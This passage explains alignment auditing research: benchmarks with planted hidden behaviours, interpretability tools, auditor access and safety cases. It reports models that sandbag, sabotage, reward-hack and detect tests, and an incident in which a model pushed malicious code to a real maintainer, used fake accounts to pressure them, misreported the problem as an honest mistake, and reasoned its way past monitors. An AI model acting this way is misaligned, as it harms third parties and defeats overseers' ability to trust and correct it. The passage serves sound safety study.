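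The researchers made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training against confessions. They planted it with either 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. To prevent confessions, they trained the models on answers with anything revealing removed. For half the models, they also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, which made those models harder to audit.

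The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model, or 896 times per tool. These are some of the results:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
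| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant, so it can also write the user's turn. This exposed the favouritism toward Anthropic researchers, because the model generated turns in which users said they worked at Anthropic. The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts and collects the results.

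None of the tools that look inside the model did as well as the best three. On models trained with documents and the weaker protection against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger protection, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and discovered the behaviour in eight.

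The researchers had checked in advance that their tools could produce informative evidence. They call the difference between that and the agent's success the tool-to-agent gap, and found several causes:

- The agent often left a tool unused. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never tried it.
- Some tools distracted it. Steering toward honesty made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.
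- It failed to draw the right conclusion. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

The last failure shows that correctly naming a part may not be enough even to find a flaw, because someone still has to guess what the part is doing there. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so the results are better evidence of how hard these tools are to use than of how much they could reveal to a better investigator.

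### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but usually not its layout, so every neuron in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the original. An auditor can therefore compare the two models and concentrate on the neurons that changed, rather than explain the whole model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried this on models with emergent misalignment, models with backdoors (behaviours that a hidden trigger switches on), and models that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, which should let an auditor reuse descriptions of the original neurons.

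Neurons were less impressive as detectors of harmful text. They generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This agrees with the DeepMind comparison between sparse features and linear probes. An auditor who already has examples of a problem should probably train a classifier. But someone looking for an unknown behaviour has no examples to label, so a method that needs none has an advantage.

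### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

An auditor may need only one informative part of a model to find a flaw of a familiar kind. The features for AI governance were enough to suggest the right question, and the model's answers then revealed the flaw. The auditor did not need to know what the model's other features did or how they combined. Misunderstanding a feature would only have wasted a question.

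Certifying that a model has no flaw is much harder, because any part the auditor has not understood might contain one. The auditor needs to explain everything that could produce the behaviour and have a reason to believe that the unexplained remainder cannot. The backup heads in GPT-2 show why it is unsafe to dismiss parts that seem idle. Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for tiny networks, but nobody has a comparable account of a large language model. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to provide one by decomposing models into understandable parts, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted substantially toward work that could improve safety within 18 months.

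An auditor can still estimate the chance that a flaw remains. Suppose that one model in ten is flawed, and that a method finds 80% of planted flaws and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are flawed. The method catches 80 of them and passes the other 20, along with the 900 sound models. A model that passes therefore has a 20 in 920 chance of being flawed, or about 2%. The result depends on the detection rate:

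| Share of flaws found | Where the figure comes from | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | assumed | 2.2% |
| 70% | Anthropic's red-teaming agent | 3.2% |
| 58% | the best tool in AuditBench | 4.5% |
| 22% | average for the hardest AuditBench models | 8.0% |
| 0% | a useless method | 10% |

The 70% comes from *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, in which an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations found seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, and the remaining chance of a flaw from 7% to below 1%. The AuditBench figures are only rough stand-ins, because they measure how often an agent named the behaviour, and an auditor might notice something was wrong without being able to name it.

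Adding a second method helps only if it catches flaws the first one misses. If two methods each find 80% of flaws independently, the chance of a flaw after two clean results is about 0.4%. If both miss the same flaws, the chance stays at 2.2%, the same as after one clean result. The three touchdown sensors on the Mars Polar Lander shared this weakness, since one jolt affected them all.

False alarms barely change the chance that a model with a clean result is flawed, but they greatly reduce the chance that a flagged model is. If the method also flags 10% of sound models, the chance of a flaw after a clean result rises only from 2.2% to 2.4%. But out of 1,000 models, the method flags 80 flawed ones and 90 sound ones, so more than half of the flagged models are sound. AuditBench cannot measure the false alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes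 ten guesses.

Some audits do include models with no planted behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Anthropic asked a person working with an automated agent to pick out the saboteurs from five models. Three had learned to delete data, break code or give unhelpful answers, mostly when Anthropic's own staff were using them, and two were harmless. The paper concludes that auditing can catch such saboteurs, but nobody had trained these ones to evade an audit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also used five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions. The investigators could study the models' behaviour and activations and train them further, but they could not reliably identify the underperforming ones.

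### How closely planted flaws resemble real ones

The 2% figure also assumes that the method finds real flaws as often as planted ones, which may not be true. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject changes its activations even on the first few tokens of random text. Adding this difference to the activations makes the model produce text that resembles its fine-tuning data. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave no such trace.

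Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that different versions of a model showed the same quirk about equally often. One of their tools was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its success rate, averaged over the quirks, varied greatly:

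- 41% for models trained on the quirk directly, by any of several methods;
- 11% for the subset in which the researchers worked the quirk into one of the model's original training stages instead of adding it afterwards;
- 16% for models that learned the quirk by imitating the answers of another model that had it.

The second method is probably closest to how a real flaw would arise, so its low figure is discouraging. If an audit that finds 80% of ordinary planted flaws lost the same share of its power on real ones, it would find about 21% of them, and the chance of a flaw after a clean result would be 8% instead of 2%. These numbers are only illustrative, since the models had about a billion weights and none of the quirks was dangerous.

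The tools also generally worked best when they could compare a model with an earlier version of itself. The neuron comparison also depends on having one. Developers can keep earlier versions of their own models, but a model trained in many stages may have no single version known to lack the flaw.

A deeper problem is that researchers can only plant flaws they have thought of. Nobody had predicted that training on insecure code would make GPT-4o suggest hiring a hitman, so no benchmark would have included this behaviour.

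Defenders of planted flaws have some good replies. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* points out that real models exploit the biases of reward models, for instance by telling users what they want to hear. The model with the hidden objective also withstood ordinary questioning, and tests of how it generalized suggested that it had adopted the objective broadly. This evidence suggests that the model's behaviour is realistic, but its training may still have made that behaviour unusually easy to read from its activations.

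Another reply, which Szablewski and colleagues also recommend, is to vary the training, as AuditBench does, and to distrust any method that works on only one kind of model. Their results show that making a test more realistic does not always make it harder. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, which earlier research had found to hide a quirk, lowered the oracle's success in only two of eight comparisons and raised it in two others.

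Planted flaws are most useful for rejecting methods. If a method cannot find a behaviour that researchers planted in the simplest way, auditors have little reason to trust it with subtler ones. A high score is weaker evidence for a method, because the score may depend on how the flaws were planted.

### Access to a model's inner workings

Most of these methods require access that outside auditors often lack. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for granting it. An auditor with black-box access can only choose inputs and observe outputs, while one with white-box access can also examine the weights and activations and fine-tune the model. The paper adds a third kind, outside-the-box access, which covers training data, documentation, code and the results of the developer's own tests.

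Their main argument is that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a model will behave on untested inputs, unless the auditor makes further assumptions. Queries can reveal a failure, but they are poor evidence that there are none. Black-box access also prevents decomposition. For example, an auditor cannot tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it, which matters because a user with a copy of the model could remove the filter.

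Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of white-box access with an auditor who wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. Even after testing many conversations, the auditor could say only that they had found no example. But if no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor can therefore find evidence against a specific flaw without understanding the whole model. In practice, this test would seldom clear a model, because a capable model probably represents a user's politics whether or not it panders to the user. A classifier might also miss information that the model stores in an unusual form.

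Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. In their study of neurons, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested on knowledge of cyberattacks seemed to hide that knowledge rather than remove it. A model with hidden knowledge could pass a black-box test, and someone might be able to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model.

The best tools in *AuditBench* did not examine the model's internals. This does not contradict Casper and colleagues' argument about queries, which concerns ruling flaws out, because *AuditBench* measured how often an agent found flaws. These tools also required more control than an ordinary chat service gives, such as making the model write the user's turn.

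*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more moderate position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and asking when more is necessary. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk, and show how the actual system behaves, though they show this less well if a model can detect that it is being tested. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how well Petri's conversations pass for real ones. The average score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when Petri was given real instructions, tools and code from deployed systems, which outsiders can get only through outside-the-box access. The models cheated about as often in the more realistic tests, so the less realistic ones had not been badly misleading in this case.

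Developers worry that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or work in secure rooms at the developer's offices. They compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts who visit sites. They also propose legal duties of confidentiality like those of financial auditors.

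When they wrote in January 2024, the outside audits they knew of for leading proprietary models had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. In 2026 anyone can do a white-box audit of a model with public weights, such as Llama or Qwen, but white-box access to proprietary models still depends on the developer. Even competitors can arrange to test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used activations to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, were examining their own company's model.

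## Investigating real misconduct, and what an audit can certify

In July 2026 auditors had to explain serious misconduct that nobody had planted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well language models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve protected data. It had left internet access on and turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs a model acted against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

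In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), when an outside developer noticed the problem, Mythos 5 called it an honest mistake and tried to add the code again. The maintainer never approved the code, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

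Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August the institute was unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". A model that mistakes a real person for part of an exercise needs a different remedy from one that knows the person is real and continues anyway. AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation on 23 October.

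### Replaying the incident

Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so an honest mistake was the obvious explanation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested it for AISI by replaying the run with altered information:

1. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of the work so far with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.
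2. They removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program invented the replies of websites, so nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

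After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it went on attacking in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25. (With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.)

These results rule out the simplest version of the honest mistake, in which Mythos 5 merely lacked information. They don't establish what it believed while it was attacking, because a direct question may prompt reasoning that the task does not. The gap between the models' answers and their conduct also depends on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. When the investigators asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos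 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

The investigators also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such a file. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial environment, although Anthropic had released the model that June. Every bad argument favoured the conclusion that would let it continue, and it gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability can't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusions let it finish its tasks, but they had no detailed information about its training and describe their evidence for this explanation as indirect.

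Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the worst run in detail, along with the eight others in which Mythos 5 exceeded its task. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic considered the worst run about as serious as an earlier incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software index. The AISI run strayed slightly less from the task, because Mythos 5 had tried permitted methods first. XenoSpectrum also reports that attacks were rarer when the harm was recognized early, but almost never stopped once begun.

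### Improvement or suspicion

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, AISI ran eight models through 100 similar invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or less. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had rated its behaviour in alignment tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. AISI's results overstate the gap between the two, because Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs. Even so, the earlier tests gave little warning of a difference this large.

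Newer Claude models attacked far less. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped. AISI can't rule out that these models behaved well because they suspected a test. They raised this suspicion in their written reasoning much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result may be weak evidence of how it would behave in real conditions.

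AISI's investigators acknowledge that they depended heavily on what the models wrote while working or in answer to questions, and that it is unclear how to verify these statements. Motivated reasoning makes this problem worse. They cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident, in which a transcript monitor would probably not have raised an alarm because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look acceptable. An investigator would therefore want evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account of itself.

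### Describing activations in words

One source of such evidence is the natural language autoencoder, the tool for describing whole activations in words that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026. One copy of the model under study, the verbalizer V, writes a few paragraphs about an activation h, and a second copy, the reconstructor R, tries to rebuild h from that text alone. Training reduces the average of

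‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. It has two stages:

1. Another model summarizes many pieces of text. The verbalizer learns to write each summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this stage, the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance.
2. The verbalizer then writes its own descriptions. Reinforcement learning makes it likelier to produce those that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to use them better. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's language from drifting too far. The explained variance rises to between 60% and 80%.

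The formula doesn't require a description to be true, so the researchers checked the descriptions in other ways. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the change was strong enough, Opus 4.6 usually ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked only about half the time.

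Training data provided another check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. These examples were evidence that anyone could inspect without trusting the tool that had led to them.

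The method also helped in the exercise with the hidden objective. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without the model's training data, an automated auditor found the objective 12% to 15% of the time with these descriptions, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. Even with the descriptions, the auditor failed in more than five attempts out of six.

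For an incident like AISI's, the most relevant use is detecting suspicions that a model does not write down. In a test of destructive behaviour in coding, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, although it never said so. In ordinary conversations, the figure was below 1%. This difference shows that the descriptions respond to something real, but a tool that only detected test-like text would produce the same difference, whether or not the model suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that making tests more realistic lowered the figure, which fits both explanations. They acknowledge that nobody can check the descriptions directly against what the model believes.

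### How a description can mislead

The descriptions contain invented details. The one for the rabbit couplet quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Such errors can survive training because the reconstructor learns patterns in the verbalizer's wording. If the verbalizer mentions a white jacket whenever the text is silly verse, the reconstructor learns that "white jacket" means silly verse and can use the false detail to rebuild the activation well. The description then gets a good score, but someone who read it literally would be wrong about the text.

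A false statement about the model's motives is much harder to catch than an invented quotation, which anyone can check against the text. Yet motives are what an auditor most wants to know about. Anthropic's researchers therefore rely on themes that recur, especially over neighbouring tokens, and look for independent confirmation. A description can get the specifics wrong and still be right about the general subject.

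*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that accurate reconstruction may be the wrong goal altogether, because a description can identify an activation without explaining what it contains. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying what the same activations contained.

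*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points to another weakness of scoring one reconstruction at a time. In a one-dimensional example, one description fits activations of 1 and −1 with equal probability, and another fits 2, 0 and −2 with probabilities of 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. The best single guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so the usual training can't reward one description over the other. Lek and colleagues instead trained the verbalizer using the whole range of activations that fit a description. In three model families, this kept the benefits of the usual training while limiting the growth of invented claims.

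More training does not reliably help. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests closer to an auditor's work, such as catching a model that silently makes something up. All the scores improved early in training, but some fell when training continued. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens about every activation it reads. An investigator could use it on a few crucial moments in a transcript, such as the point where Mythos 5 first called the maintainer a persona, but it would be impractical for every token of a long run.

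### From complete accounts to useful ones

Natural language autoencoders are better suited to helping with a particular safety problem than to showing how a model computes its answers. Two leading teams have moved toward the first aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that complete reverse engineering was no longer their main goal. They would start from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try simple methods first, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real problem and have checkable results.

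Their main reason was that ambitious reverse engineering had made disappointing progress. They had also learned, partly from seeing sparse features fail to beat linear probes, that a method can score better on the field's own measures without becoming more useful. A proxy task makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves about this. Another reason was that models had become capable enough to show worrying behaviour worth studying directly.

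Anthropic's team has shifted too. It aims to improve safety within 18 months, which is itself a reason to give up on completeness, since nothing from the past few years suggests that a full account of a leading model could arrive that soon. Jack Lindsey, who announced the shift in December 2026, also wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, changing Claude's behaviour only in narrow contexts. AISI's investigators suspected that this had happened with Mythos 5, which answered questions about the attack sensibly and then carried it out.

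Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had gone further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), arguing that the original aim was a mistake. In their view, neural networks are complex systems whose behaviour cannot be reduced to a few neat mechanisms, any more than a brain's can. A terabyte-sized model might need an explanation too long for anyone to understand. They also pointed to a decade of methods that had seemed promising and then disappointed. They prefer to work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons and asking how these relate to behaviour.

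The history is a good reason for caution, and the directions behind emergent misalignment show that top-down work can succeed without an account of every part. But complexity alone does not determine whether a system can be decomposed. People understand the 6502 despite its complexity, while the timing of Thompson's circuit, with 32 working cells, remains unexplained. Size does not determine it either, since a few formulas describe most of what the modular addition network's 227,000 weights do. The objection is strongest if language models contain a very large number of small, unrelated regularities for which no short description exists. The evidence on interference weights and on the 150 pieces behind one word makes this plausible but does not prove it.

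Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on weight-sparse models, defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that knowing the mechanism helps most when different explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, an honest model and one that is biding its time may give identical answers in every test. He compares the gain to a programmer's switch from print statements to a debugger. He also expects real understanding to remain useful as models change, whereas a technique tuned to today's models may stop working without notice. He thinks progress is measurable because researchers can check whether circuits are getting smaller while remaining faithful.

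AISI's uncertainty about the newer Claude models is close to the case Gao describes, because better values and better recognition of tests would both lower the attack rate. His measure of progress is easier to dispute. In experiments on sparse circuits, Drori found small circuits that failed on slightly different sentences, so a shrinking circuit indicates progress only if the tests of faithfulness are hard enough.

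In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi set out what the ambitious programme has to assume. They hold that a trained network contains implicit explanations that researchers can extract. The explanations they want describe the model itself rather than its task, refer to things that really exist in the model, trace causes step by step, and could be shown to be false. For the programme to succeed, people must also be able to understand these explanations, an assumption they call explanatory optimism and present as a conjecture. If a network relied on concepts no human could learn, a true explanation of it would be useless to an auditor.

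Nanda is less hostile to interpretability than the change at DeepMind might suggest. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that no current approach to interpretability is likely to become reliable enough to show that a model is not deceptive. Its tools make errors, and researchers can't rule out that they have missed something important. But he doesn't expect behavioural tests to be reliable either, and a capable model might deliberately defeat them. He therefore wants interpretability to be one of several safeguards, each of which may catch what another misses. This is sensible as long as the safeguards fail for different reasons, but the same bad argument can mislead both a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and an investigator who questions the model.

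### What rules and safety cases require

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Developers who sign it commit to assessing specified risks, including large cyberattacks and loss of control, with evaluations that are at least state of the art, such as adversarial testing and model organisms. They must usually also bring in independent evaluators. They then have to explain to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine this justification.

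OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduces safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The company requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. Unlike a list of test results, a safety case has to connect the evidence to a stated claim. How much anyone must understand about the model depends on that claim:

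| Claim | Possible evidence | Is partial understanding enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer looked for known dangers with current methods | Records of tests, audits and trials on planted flaws | Yes |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Repeated failure, including after fine-tuning meant to bring the ability out | Usually |
| The model cannot do serious harm even if it tries | Tests of its containment, permissions and monitoring | Yes, if people understand the containment well |
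| A particular cause explains an incident | Replays, activation readings and training data that agree | Yes |
| The model will rarely misbehave in a known kind of use | Many realistic trials | Yes, if it behaves the same when tested |
| The model will not misbehave on any input | A proof or an account that covers every mechanism involved | No |

The third claim depends least on the model's inner workings. AISI's test ran with an open internet connection, which Anthropic notes is no longer standard in the institute's cyber testing. Engineers can examine a network connection the way they examine other designed systems, and closing it protects outsiders whatever the model's motives are. That argument does not apply to a product whose customers want it to use the internet.

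For such products, developers mostly have to rely on the fifth claim, and its limits are easy to calculate. Claude Opus 5.5 attacked nobody in 300 runs of AISI's scenarios. If those runs were independent and typical of real use, its true attack rate would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence, which still allows nearly 10,000 attacks in a million similar tasks. Showing by the same method that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million runs without an attack. However, AISI repeated 100 scenarios three times each, so the runs were not fully independent, and the model may have suspected it was being tested.

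Activation readings can strengthen this kind of case without explaining the whole model. If a validated reading showed no sign of suspicion during the clean runs, a developer could argue with more confidence that the model would behave the same way in use. The code also requires developers to state the conditions under which a justification fails. A developer with partial evidence can do this by writing that the argument no longer holds if a new version starts to recognize tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability. If a safety case states which reading it depends on and how often that reading has been wrong, a reviewer can at least see where false confidence could arise.

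Only the last claim would need the programme Gao defends, since any mechanism left unexplained might produce the misconduct. The proofs by Gross and colleagues show that a limit on the unexplained remainder quickly becomes useless, even in tiny networks. Neither the EU code nor a safety case requires this claim, because both are based on acceptable risk.
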